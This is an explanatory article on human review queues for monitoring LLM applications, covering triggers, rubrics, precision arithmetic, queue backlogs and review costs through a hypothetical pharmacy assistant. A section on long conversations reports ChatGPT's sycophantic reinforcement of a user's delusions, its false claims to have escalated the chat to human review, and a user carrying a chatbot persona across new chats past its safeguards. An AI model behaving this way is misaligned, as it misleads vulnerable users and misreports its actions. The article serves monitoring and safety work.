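# Human review queues for monitoring LLM applications: triggers, rubrics and agreement between reviewers

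## How a review queue works

A review queue is a managed list of stored interactions with a large language model (LLM) application, each waiting for a person to judge it. Vendors of monitoring software usually call it an annotation queue. Companies run these queues because ordinary monitoring misses many of the faults in LLM applications. A server can respond on time and log no error while giving a customer a wrong answer in fluent English. Hoover and Potts, in *Annotate traces to improve LLM quality with Datadog Agent Observability*, list shifts in tone, invented details, off-topic replies and incomplete reasoning among the faults that can appear while speed and usage figures look normal. Finding such faults often takes a human reader, but a busy product produces far more conversations than its owner can pay people to read. A queue's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how the company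 selects conversations for review and how reliable the reviewers' judgments are.

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain runs a support assistant on its website, where customers ask about opening hours, deliveries, repeat prescriptions and medicines.

| The pharmacy chain's assistant | |
| --- | --- |
| Conversations a day | 50,000 |
| Failures among them | 500 |
| Share of failures that the automated judge flags | 80% |
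| Share of good conversations that it flags as well | 5% |
| Conversations that reviewers can judge in a day | 400 |

A failure is a conversation that reviewers would mark as unacceptable if they applied the chain's rubric correctly. The rubric is the set of written questions, answer scales and examples that reviewers use to judge conversations, and each quality they score separately, such as factual accuracy, is a dimension. The prevalence of failures, meaning their share of all conversations, is 1% here. The automated judge is a second model that scores the assistant's answers without a person. Its recall, the share of all failures that it flags, is 80% here. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are failures, and a judge with good recall can have poor precision when failures are rare. The last row shows the chain's review capacity, the number of conversations people can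 judge properly rather than just click through.

A real company would have to estimate the figure of 500 using the same imperfect judge and the same 400 reviews.

### From message to verdict

A customer writes that she takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The assistant says she can, at the dose on the packet. This conversation fails the chain's rubric, which requires the assistant to pass any question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. The customer has no way of knowing that, and she presses the thumbs-up button.

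The application stores the exchange as a trace, which holds her message, the reply, the passages the assistant retrieved from the chain's leaflets, and any tool calls (requests to other software, such as a look-up of her prescriptions). Monitoring tools break a trace into records, one for each step, which vendors call spans or observations. Automated scores are added to the trace as they come in.

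The judge scores the conversation within seconds. *Core Concepts*, in the documentation for the monitoring tool Langfuse, describes two settings that control this step: an evaluator defines how to score, and a rule selects which incoming records to score, using filters and a sampling rate. The pharmacy's judge scores every record, and it gives the ibuprofen answer 0.3 out of 1 for its handling of medical questions.

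A trigger, which is a rule with a condition, now sends the trace to the review queue. The condition here is a score below 0.5, the threshold that Hoover and Potts use as their example. From then on, the trace carries a mark called a flag. Other triggers respond to complaints or technical errors, or select traces at random.

A trace that matches a rule may still never reach a reviewer. According to Datadog's *Automation Rules*, a rule can send at most 5% of its matching traces to a queue, a queue holds at most 1,000 records, and the rule pauses when the queue is full. Rules act only on traces as they arrive, so a trace that arrives during a pause presumably stays out of the queue unless somebody adds it later. These limits are reasonable for spotting patterns, but a team that wants a person to see every match, as it might for messages about suicide, would need another way to add traces to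 the queue.

The ibuprofen trace enters the queue, and a pharmacist opens it at nine the next morning. She or he reads the exchange and the leaflet passages, marks the trace as a fail and adds a line explaining why. A colleague then rings the customer. An engineer tightens the assistant's instructions and adds the conversation to the tests that the chain runs before each release. If the customer had described an overdose, the pharmacist would have escalated the case, which means passing it to someone with more expertise or with the authority to act, possibly outside the company.

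### Blocking review and review afterwards

By nine the next morning, the customer may well have taken the ibuprofen. The pharmacy reviews answers after they are sent, so its reviewers can limit or repair harm to this customer and prevent harm to later ones, but they cannot stop the answer from reaching her. Blocking review can stop an answer because it must finish before an output or action takes effect, but it delays every case and requires a reviewer for each one.

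*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state would let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne under three stages of physician review, which move from approval before release to checks afterwards. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must at first approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The company can apply to move to the second stage when physicians and the AI have agreed in at least 95% of cases, over hundreds of cases, and the AI has missed no hard stop. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or an age under 18, that requires the system to block the request or hand it to a person. In the second stage, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the fact. In the third, they audit a monthly sample of at least 10%,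 along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. A critical failure at any point returns the pilot to full physician review.

Legion Health's pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions reduces physician review after fixed numbers of requests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician checks the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, and then check random samples each month. Another company, Doctronic, could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of AI Policy now requires 250 within each group of medications, which makes sense because the old rule would have let the company advance with hardly any checked cases for some of its drugs.

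Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which the consumer group sent in May, objects that designs of this sort make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That description is fair, since with a 10% sample nobody has to look at nine out of ten prescriptions unless something goes visibly wrong. Whether this justifies retaining blocking review depends on how harmful a wrong prescription would be and how soon somebody would notice it. An acne cream and an antidepressant differ on both counts. The Utah Office of AI Policy reasons similarly, asking for more evidence as the possible harm grows.

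With 50,000 conversations a day and only 400 reviews, the pharmacy chain could not hold every conversation until a person had reviewed it. It could hold a narrow class of actions, such as changes to prescriptions, until a person approves them. Software can also block answers. Microsoft's privacy documentation for the models it hosts for other companies describes filters that check prompts and answers while a model is generating, and a separate process that looks for abuse. The filters can stop an answer before a person has reviewed anything.

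### Reviewers, user ratings and automated judges

The ibuprofen trace now has a thumbs-up from the customer, a 0.3 from the judge and a fail from the pharmacist. Langfuse stores each as a score with a name, a value and a data type. This shared format makes the results easy to compare, but people can easily forget that they measure different things.

A customer who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer may not be able to judge whether the reply is correct, so her thumbs-up shows only that it pleased her. A thumbs-down is more useful to a reviewer, but customers also give one when a correct answer disappoints them, such as when the assistant rightly refuses an early refill. Most users of most products don't rate replies at all, so the ratings come only from those who chose to give one.

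The judge applies something close to the rubric to every conversation, more cheaply than any team of pharmacists could. The chain can learn the judge's error rates only by comparing its scores with human verdicts on the same traces. Hoover and Potts send traces with low judge scores or thumbs-down ratings to human reviewers, and use the reviewers' verdicts as the ground truth for correcting the judge. Two pharmacists can disagree about the same answer, so these verdicts are not strictly ground truth, but a human verdict under a written rubric is usually the best standard available. A few lines of code can check whether a reply contains a valid branch telephone number without a judge or a reviewer, and Langfuse recommends code for checks of that sort.

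### What the verdict is for

Suppose another customer asks the assistant how to alter a paper prescription from 10 tablets to 100, and the assistant refuses. Someone enforcing the chain's terms of use would mark the conversation as a violation. Someone measuring product quality would mark it as a pass, because the assistant was right to refuse. Someone building a test set would save it with the refusal as the expected answer. A single pass/fail button cannot record all three judgments, and a team that has not settled the purpose of its reviews will get mixed verdicts that look like disagreement but come from reviewers judging different things.

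Enforcement depends on a person's conduct, which one message seldom establishes. The reviewer therefore needs to see the pattern, such as repeated attempts by the same customer, perhaps from several accounts. The reviewer also needs a policy to apply and some authority to act on it. At Microsoft, automated systems look for signs of recurring abuse, AI models review a sample of the material, and authorized employees review it where necessary. These employees can open prompts and answers only if the system has flagged them or they belong to a potentially abusive pattern. They look up one request at a time, with a manager's approval. Microsoft's page on abuse monitoring describes their task as confirming or correcting the classification under predefined guidelines.

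A mistake in this kind of review can lead to somebody losing their account, so enforcement needs an appeal process. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In that period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. The error rate across all bans is hard to infer from these figures, because few banned users appealed and those who did were surely not typical. But the overturned bans would have been hard to reverse without an appeal process.

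When the purpose is product quality, reviewers judge the assistant and need to know the subject, so the pharmacy chain needs pharmacists. For finding recurring failures, Datadog's *Annotation Queues* suggests product managers and engineers alongside domain experts. Reviewers need the whole trace because the fix depends on whether the assistant gave a wrong answer from a correct leaflet or faithfully repeated an outdated one. They seldom need to know who the customer was. If the chain also wants to know how often the assistant fails, they must review some conversations that nobody flagged.

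Reviewers who produce data for tests or training need to record more than a verdict. A test case needs an expected answer, and Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* lets reviewers write down the output the model should have produced. For a lasting test set, Datadog recommends a varied sample of good and bad traces and a team of domain experts who label consistently. If the data will be used to check the automated judge, reviewers have to score the same criteria as the judge, preferably without having seen its scores. Datadog's standard review screen shows automated results next to the trace, which helps with diagnosis but makes blind scoring harder. Hoover and Potts write that 100 to 200 annotated traces are often enough to improve a judge meaningfully, but they give no data for the figure, so a team should treat it as a starting point.

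Findings from reviews done for one purpose can be useful for another. Anthropic says its safeguards staff work with fine-tuning teams on harmful outputs that its detection systems have flagged. The remedies include updating the reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, and adjusting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. Such reuse is sensible as long as people remember how the traces were selected, because conversations that were flagged because a user looked abusive are a poor sample of ordinary use.

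### The parts of a queue

Every queue needs definitions of the scores that reviewers can give. Langfuse stores these in a score configuration. Its guide *Build a human-in-the-loop scoring workflow* gives a customer support example with three permitted values, "excellent", "acceptable" and "poor". Langfuse checks each verdict against the configuration, including verdicts sent from a company's own review tool, and a value outside the list fails the check. Datadog's equivalent is a label schema, in which each label can also have a pass/fail mark and a space for reasons. A queue's owner can edit the schema later, but Datadog leaves existing labels unchanged. One queue can therefore hold verdicts made under two versions of the rubric, so someone has to keep track of when the schema changed.

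The queue also needs reviewers. Marlies (2025) announced in *Annotation Queue Assignments* that Langfuse users could assign team members to particular queues. Datadog distinguishes reviewers, who may take any unassigned trace in a queue, from assignees, who receive particular traces. Datadog's queue restrictions control who may annotate traces, and a separate project setting controls who may view them. A pharmacy with health questions in its traces would need to restrict both.

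Each item in the queue has a state. In Langfuse, a new item starts as pending, according to *Interface CreateAnnotationQueueItemRequest*, and *Interface AnnotationQueueItem* includes a field for completion time. Weights & Biases, which sells a similar tool, marks items as unstarted, in progress, completed or skipped. If reviewers skip the hard cases and the team counts only completed items, its figures will leave out the hard cases. "Completed" can mean that one reviewer has finished or that the item has met the queue's review requirements. LangSmith archives an item when it has met those requirements, whether or not the person looking at the list has finished with it, according to LangChain's *List annotation queue items*. If the pharmacy wants two pharmacists to review every trace, an item still needs a second review after the first pharmacist finishes.

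The last step is to export the verdicts. Datadog keeps an annotated trace and its labels for 90 days, or for the customer's usual retention period if that is longer, so a team may need to have exported last year's failures to compare against them. The spreadsheet export puts each reviewer's answers in separate columns, while the export to a test dataset can merge them. When it does, it averages numeric scores and keeps a category only if every reviewer chose it. If two pharmacists choose "wrong advice" and a third chooses "missing referral", the merged value is empty. Yes/no labels go by majority, and a tie counts as "true", so if two reviewers disagree on both a "harmful" label and an "acceptable" label, the trace is marked as both. The individual answers remain in the record's metadata, and a queue manager can avoid the merging rules by comparing the responses and saving a final score for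 export.

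## Rules that send an interaction to review

A typical trigger has a filter that picks out the relevant traffic, a threshold on some score, and a sampling rate that sets what share of the matching traces goes to reviewers. The pharmacy chain's rule for badly handled medical questions might look like this in the search syntax that Datadog documents:

| Part of the rule | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Filter | `env:prod @ml_app:pharmacy-assistant @parent_id:undefined` |
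| Threshold | `@evaluation.medical_questions.value:<0.5` |
| Sampling rate | 5% |
| Destination | Annotation queue for pharmacists |

The first two terms restrict the rule to the live version of this application. The third selects only the top-level record of each exchange, not its intermediate steps, so one bad answer doesn't enter the queue several times. The threshold applies to the judge's score for medical questions, which the chain named itself. Datadog advises teams to start at a rate of 1% or 2% and raise it once they know how much traffic matches. Even at the maximum rate of 5%, the queue may receive very few failures, depending on how many traces match and how many of those contain failures.

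### What a flag is worth

The judge flags 80% of the pharmacy's 500 daily failures, or 400, and 5% of its 49,500 good conversations, or 2,475. That makes 2,875 flags a day with a precision of 13.9%, which means about six in seven flagged conversations are fine.

For prevalence *p*, recall *r* and a share *f* of good conversations that the judge flags by mistake, the general formula is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

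The precision is low mostly because failures are rare. If 10% of conversations were failures, the same judge with the same error rates would have a precision of 64%. Limiting a rule to a riskier kind of question can therefore improve precision a lot without changing the judge. Even a precision of 13.9% is useful, since a flagged conversation is about 14 times as likely to be a failure as one picked at random.

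With a sampling rate of 5%, the rule sends about 144 of the 2,875 flagged conversations to the queue each day. The judge catches 400 of the day's 500 failures, but a pharmacist sees only about 20 of them through this rule. A company that reports the judge's recall as the recall of its whole review process would greatly overstate how many failures its pharmacists see.

The chain can also raise or lower the threshold. The middle row of the table below uses the chain's figures, and the other two use plausible assumptions for the same judge.

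| Flag if the score is below | Recall | Good conversations flagged | Flags a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1% | 745 | 33.6% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5% | 2,875 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 20% | 10,375 | 4.6% |

The strictest setting more than doubles precision, but it loses 150 true flags a day. One of them would be the ibuprofen conversation, which scored exactly 0.3. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 7,500 flags, of which 75 are failures. That is 1%, so for these extra flags the judge does no better than picking conversations at random. Precision for the whole set of flags doesn't show this, so a team considering a looser threshold should look separately at the flags it would add.

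The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had an LLM score messages from 0 to 10 for 28 features, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They used a cutoff of seven for most features but raised it to nine for those that concerned harm, to maximize precision. This suited a study that described past conversations. A team looking for users in danger now would usually want a lower cutoff for harm, because missing a case is worse than reviewing a conversation unnecessarily.

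A Microsoft team set a minimum for recall instead. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for eight chatbot behaviors that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. A lightweight classifier screened every response, using the highest threshold that caught at least 90% of the positives in a development set. An LLM judge then checked only the responses the classifier flagged. On test responses labeled by a person, the combination had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the judge alone, and it needed 73% fewer calls to the judge. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, it needed 97.1% fewer calls.

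Using two stages looks like a good approach for any large product, but precision would be lower than 0.86 on live traffic. Akpinar and colleagues chose test responses with many positives because a random sample would have contained too few to study. Precision falls when the behavior is rarer, as the formula above shows.

### When the condition is very rare

The events that safety teams look for are rarer than failures at the pharmacy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that around 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

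Suppose a detector with the pharmacy judge's error rates screened a million of these users. About 700 would show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector would flag 560 of them, along with 49,965 others. Its precision would be 1.1% for psychosis or mania and 2.3% for suicidal planning or intent. To reach 50% precision for psychosis and mania at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,800 unaffected users.

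Rates per message are lower still, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate it estimates for messages that indicate psychosis or mania. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives no precision or recall for OpenAI's own detectors, so outsiders can't tell how it balances false positives against missed cases.

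Georgetown Law (2025) criticizes OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified the conversations behind its estimates. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that 0.07% is at most a tenth of the rate of psychosis or mania in the general population, so the detectors may be missing most cases. The post allows that the figure may instead be low because most people with these conditions don't show them in their messages. Its comparison for suicidal thinking is weaker because it sets OpenAI's weekly figure against an annual rate of about 5%.

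False positives could also inflate the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce the whole psychosis figure even if it found no real cases. The estimates are therefore good evidence that these conversations are a small percentage, but the exact rate remains uncertain.

### Triggers that do not need a low score

At a threshold of 0.5, the pharmacy's judge misses 100 failures a day. The chain can look for them with triggers that use other information. *Signal-Based Triage Queue*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, provides three default rules, which pick out technical errors, negative feedback and scores below 0.5. Potato also ranks the matches. These defaults are a sensible start for most products. Potato skips a badly written rule and logs a warning, so a typing mistake could disable one trigger while the others keep filling the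 queue.

**User complaints** catch errors that customers can notice. A customer who drives to a branch the assistant said was open and finds it shut knows the answer was wrong. Complaints miss errors that sound right, such as the ibuprofen answer. A button in the chat attaches the complaint to the trace, but if the customer emails support instead, someone has to find the conversation and add it to the queue.

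**Technical errors and retries** catch breakdowns in the software. If the look-up of a customer's prescriptions fails, the assistant may answer anyway without that information. In a retry, either the software automatically repeats a failed request or a customer asks the same question three times in different words. A customer's retries often mean that the assistant never answered the question, even though every reply arrived on time. This trigger misses wrong answers that read well when the software is working normally, and it wastes reviews on faults that a retry has already fixed.

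**Sensitive topics and high-stakes actions** can justify a review however the judge rates the answer. The pharmacy might flag every mention of an overdose and every attempt to change a prescription. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists several tools for finding concerning content, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Blocklists and hashes take little compute and are predictable, but they miss anything new or reworded. A topic trigger also misses a customer who describes an overdose without using any of the expected words, and most conversations it flags will be ones the assistant handled well.

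**Unfamiliar input** means a message unlike the product's earlier traffic. Software can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flag messages whose embeddings are far from all earlier ones. When a manufacturer recalls a medicine, for example, this could flag questions that nobody has written a rule for. The judge's scores are also least trustworthy on such questions, because no one has compared them with human verdicts. But this trigger would miss the ibuprofen conversation, because customers ask about common painkillers every day, and it will flag many typing errors and jokes.

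**Random selection** doesn't require anyone to predict what might go wrong. It can find any kind of failure in proportion to how often it happens, but it does so slowly. Among the 47,125 conversations that the judge doesn't flag each day, 100 are failures, so a reviewer would have to read about 470 to find one, which is more than the chain can review in a day. Companies still include random traces, partly because they can use them to estimate the overall failure rate.

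**Disagreement between judges** flags borderline cases. A team can run two different judges, or one judge several times, and send the conversation to a person when the verdicts differ. Akpinar and colleagues asked a judge for three independent verdicts on every combination of response and behavior, and all three matched in 86.8% of cases. Reviewing the remaining 13% or so would be a lot of work, though the study's set contained more difficult material than ordinary traffic does. A split verdict can also reveal an unclear rubric. This trigger misses cases where the judges all make the same mistake.

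### Unsure, or sure that a specialist is needed

An automated judge can send a case to a person because its verdict is uncertain, or because it has classified the case as needing an expert. Suppose a customer writes "I took all of them". Repeated runs of the judge might split between an overdose and a finished course of antibiotics, so a reviewer should start with the earlier messages. If another customer asks to change the dose of a blood thinner, every run might indicate that only a pharmacist should answer, and the case should go straight to one.

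*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a chain of three LLM agents, modeled on a frontline worker, a clinical supervisor and a compliance officer. Each agent labels a text "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate". To choose the label, the program calls the model repeatedly and drops a label once the evidence shows that it can't be the most likely one. The agent returns the last remaining label, or "escalate" if the budget of calls runs out first. An "escalate" label can therefore mean either that the other two labels were ruled out or that the calls ran out before one label remained. A text that all three agents escalate goes to a clinician.

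"Escalate" can therefore mean that the model kept choosing that label, or that the program ran out of calls. With budgets of 10 and 50 calls, the system escalated every text because it never had enough samples to settle on any label. A clinician would have learned nothing about those texts from the label. Karnam and Joshi acknowledge the problem and suggest recording which kind of escalation took place. They would probably also have to change their definition of the label, which reserves it for "genuine uncertainty, not content sensitivity" and so leaves no clear label for cases where the model is certain an expert should look. Two labels would be better, and a separate field for the reason would take up almost no storage.

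Their results on precision are encouraging but rest on few texts. On 161 texts about suicide and self-harm, the adaptive system had a budget of 100 calls per text and used 80 to 90. It wrongly marked 9.5% of safe texts as unsafe, compared with 15.9% for a single call. These percentages are consistent with about four mistakes in 42 safe texts and seven in 44, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Both figures also leave out escalated texts, so a system can improve them by escalating more of the hard ones, though here the share that reached a person rose only from 2.5% to 3.7%.

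The extra calls didn't improve recall, and the system still marked 28.3% of unsafe texts as safe. In a second test, with 50 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, every working version missed the same five. Karnam and Joshi found that two of these posts explicitly denied suicidal intent, one was by someone caring for another person, and two expressed distress indirectly. The test counted every post in that forum as unsafe, so some of the five may not have been mistakes. The two indirect posts are more worrying. The model gave the same answer to them on every call, so a trigger based on disagreement wouldn't have sent them to a reviewer.

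### Harm that builds up over a long conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, became convinced that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world rested on him. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Many of its messages might seem merely gushing to a reviewer who read them individually.

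Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the full transcripts of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). He ran classifiers on them that OpenAI had developed and released as part of its research with MIT. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness" (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

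Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, explain how such classifiers work. An LLM first checks a whole conversation for five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. If it finds a relevant theme, it then answers narrower questions about single messages, such as whether the assistant used a pet name. Phang and colleagues meant the results as statistics about patterns of use and warned that the classifiers might misjudge individual conversations. Running them on one man's transcripts goes beyond that intended use, although a few misreadings would not easily explain a rate of 85% over so many messages.

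The normal rate is less clear. If ChatGPT showed "unwavering agreement" in 60% of its messages to everybody, a threshold of 50% would flag nearly every user. Moore and colleagues' evidence has the same gap. They found markers of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in more than 80% of chatbot messages to 19 people who reported psychological harm, but they had no comparison group of unharmed users. They also don't present their features as unique to delusional conversations. A company would need to run the classifiers on a random sample of ordinary conversations before turning either result into a trigger.

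Even so, the transcripts are strong evidence that OpenAI had tools that could have drawn attention to Brooks. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is uncertain whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time, and Landymore notes that the company hadn't said it was. If it wasn't, there was no signal to disconnect, but the practical failure was much the same, because a score doesn't lead anyone to read a conversation unless a rule acts on it.

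Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Both claims were false, and Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT could neither send a conversation to human review nor see whether automatic systems had flagged it. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked the team to escalate his report to trust and safety and got another generic message. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

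False promises of this kind are worse than having no reporting feature, because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Whenever the pharmacy's assistant tells a customer that it has passed a question to a pharmacist, a few lines of code can check whether it made the request and flag the conversation if it didn't. Datadog's rules can't do this check, because each rule examines one span at a time and can't refer to the steps beneath it. The pharmacy's code would have to save the result as a score, which the rule could then use as a filter.

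### Messages, conversations and accounts

A trigger on single messages acts fastest and suits cases where one message is enough to justify a review, such as a customer saying they have just taken an overdose. It works poorly for harm that develops slowly. Among the 391,562 messages they analyzed, Moore and colleagues confirmed only 69 in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, even though these users had been through severe episodes. A trigger on such messages would rarely have fired. A single flattering or affectionate reply is usually harmless, so Akpinar and colleagues treat each detection as a risk factor and propose adding detections up over time.

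The rule for combining the results for single messages affects how many harmless conversations go to review. Phang and colleagues marked a conversation as positive if any one message was, and note that this can produce false positives in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent. It would then flag 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 87% of those with 200. Most heavy users would end up in the queue. A rule based on the share of positive messages, or on several in a row, avoids most of these false positives.

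The arithmetic is optimistic because mistakes within a conversation probably aren't independent. If a user is writing a novel with a sentient robot in it, a classifier may misread the robot's lines a hundred times. Akpinar and colleagues found that detections in a set of delusional conversations persisted from one turn to the next far more often than chance would predict. This fits their view that risky behavior comes in clusters, but repeated misreadings could also produce clusters. A person has to read a long stretch of the conversation to tell whether a cluster reflects risky behavior or repeated misreadings.

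Conversation triggers also require a count that carries over from one turn to the next. Monitoring tools often store each turn of a chat as a separate trace, and Datadog's rules don't support conditions such as "more than five matches". In its documentation, Datadog suggests using a monitor, which is a separate alerting feature, or rewriting the condition so that it applies to one span. The pharmacy's application could keep a running total for each conversation and attach it to every new record as a custom metric. An ordinary rule could then send the record to review when the total passes five.

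A per-conversation count resets to zero when the user opens a new chat. One person studied by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Only an account-level trigger would have connected these chats. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, so a per-account count should pick out a fairly small group. OpenAI flags accounts as well as conversations.

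At the pharmacy, an account trigger could flag a customer who has asked for an early refill of the same sleeping tablets in six chats. The assistant may have correctly refused each time and received a high score from the judge, and no single chat would give a pharmacist reason to call her. The trigger would miss the same customer if she asked without logging in or used her husband's account. The trigger also requires the chain to keep a record of her health questions over several weeks, which a trigger on single messages does not.

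## Choosing what to review when flags exceed capacity

If the pharmacy chain drops its 5% sampling rate and sends every flag to reviewers, 2,875 conversations enter the queue each day. The pharmacists read 400, so the backlog grows by 2,475 a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes are expensive, gives the general rule:

tomorrow's backlog = max(0, today's backlog + new work − capacity)

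Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of items that reviewers finish per day. After 30 days the chain would have 74,250 unread flags, and a new one would wait about six months, too long for a review to help the customer who asked about ibuprofen.

A cap on the queue shortens the wait but discards flags regardless of urgency. With Datadog's limit of 1,000 records, no flag would wait more than two and a half days. But a full queue frees up space only while pharmacists are working, so most flags raised overnight would be discarded, including one for a parent's 3 a.m. question about a feverish child.

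A team that wants quick verdicts needs some spare reviewer capacity, not just enough to match incoming flags. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply a classical formula in which the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of reviewers' time that incoming work takes up. That factor is 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, and it grows without limit as *ρ* approaches 100%. Waits also lengthen when some reviews take far longer than others.

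Besides causing delay, reviewing in order of arrival does little to prioritize failures. Arrival time is only weakly related to whether a conversation is a failure, so the 400 oldest flags contain about as many failures as 400 random ones. The table assumes that the pharmacists recognize every failure they read.

| How the chain picks its 400 reviews | Failures found |
| --- | --- |
| At random from all conversations | 4 |
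| At random from the day's flags | 56 |
| From the top of a ranking with 40% precision there | 160 |
| From the top of a perfect ranking | 400 |

A fairly mediocre ranking nearly triples the yield without any new staff.

When a team doesn't choose how to rank flags, its reviewers tend to decide for themselves which ones to read. tianpan.co's *The Annotation Queue Your Humans Quietly Stopped Reading* describes reviewers who receive 800 traces a week and have 90 minutes to judge them. They grade the first three, skip a few more and close the tab. At the post's estimate of 30 to 100 careful reviews an hour, they could have judged 150 at most. The post calls this a familiar pattern but has no data on how common it is, though the mechanism is plausible. A pharmacist with a daily target of 400 reviews has good reason to skip a 200-message conversation, so the reviews would miss most of the harm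 that builds up slowly. It would be better to drop flags under a written rule and record each dropped flag as unreviewed, so that the team can at least count them.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is a failure, *d* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of failures that she or he recognizes and puts right), *L* the cost of a missed failure and *c* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected cost is *pL*. With one, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the chain pays for the review and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses. The review is worthwhile when it lowers the total:

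*pdL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*dL*)

If a review costs $3, a missed failure costs $60 and reviewers catch every failure, a flagged output is worth reviewing when its probability of being a failure is above 5%. If reviewers catch only 70% of failures, that cut-off rises to 7.1%.

That small difference can decide whether thousands of conversations get reviewed. In the earlier table of thresholds, 2,130 of the day's flags scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and 150 of them (7.0%) were failures. The chain should review this group if its pharmacists catch every failure, but by a narrow margin should not if they catch 70%. Only 1% of the 7,500 extra flags from a threshold of 0.7 are failures, so reviewing them isn't worth $3 each on either assumption. Randomly chosen conversations aren't worth reviewing just to catch failures either, though the chain has other reasons to read some.

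The chain also has too few pharmacists by this rule. A third of the 745 flags with scores below 0.3 are failures, so even if reviewers catch only 70% of those failures, a $3 review saves about $14 on average. The chain should hire enough pharmacists to review all 745.

Until it does, $3 understates what a review costs. If the top 400 flags contain 160 failures, the next 345 contain 90, or 26%. Reviewing one of those 345 flags is worth about $16 on average if the reviewer catches every failure, so a pharmacist who reviews a less promising flag instead gives up roughly that much. Bartolucci and Vivo account for this in their cut-off, the chance of error above which a draft is reviewed. They divide the cost of reviewer time under congestion by the product of the review's effectiveness and the cost of an escaped error. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, reviewers get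 busier, and the cut-off rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so more of the moderately risky drafts go unread when they are most common.

This result comes from a model, not from observing real reviewers, but the same situation could plausibly arise at the pharmacy, such as on the morning after a manufacturer recalls a common medicine. Raising the cut-off is the right response for a team that can't add reviewers that day, but a company can plan for such days. In its *draft consolidated version of u2u code*, which covers services where users share content with each other, the UK communications regulator Ofcom asks larger and riskier services to account for sudden surges when staffing moderation.

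### The case for reviewing the riskiest first

The obvious policy is to sort flags by their probability of failure and start at the top. Under the cost rule, this is the best use of 400 reviews when the scores rank likelier failures above less likely ones, a review is equally able to change the outcome in every case, all failures cost the same, and all reviews cost the same. Then *d*, *L* and *c* are constants, and only *p* affects the order.

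Sorting the queue only requires scores that put conversations in the right order, but setting the cut-off requires accurate probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average it put its chance of resolving a conjecture at 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. More often than not, it gave a higher chance to conjectures it resolved than to those it didn't. Such estimates would be of some use for sorting a queue, but they are far too high for the cost rule. The pharmacy can convert its judge's scores into probabilities by checking what share of conversations at each score turn out to be failures.

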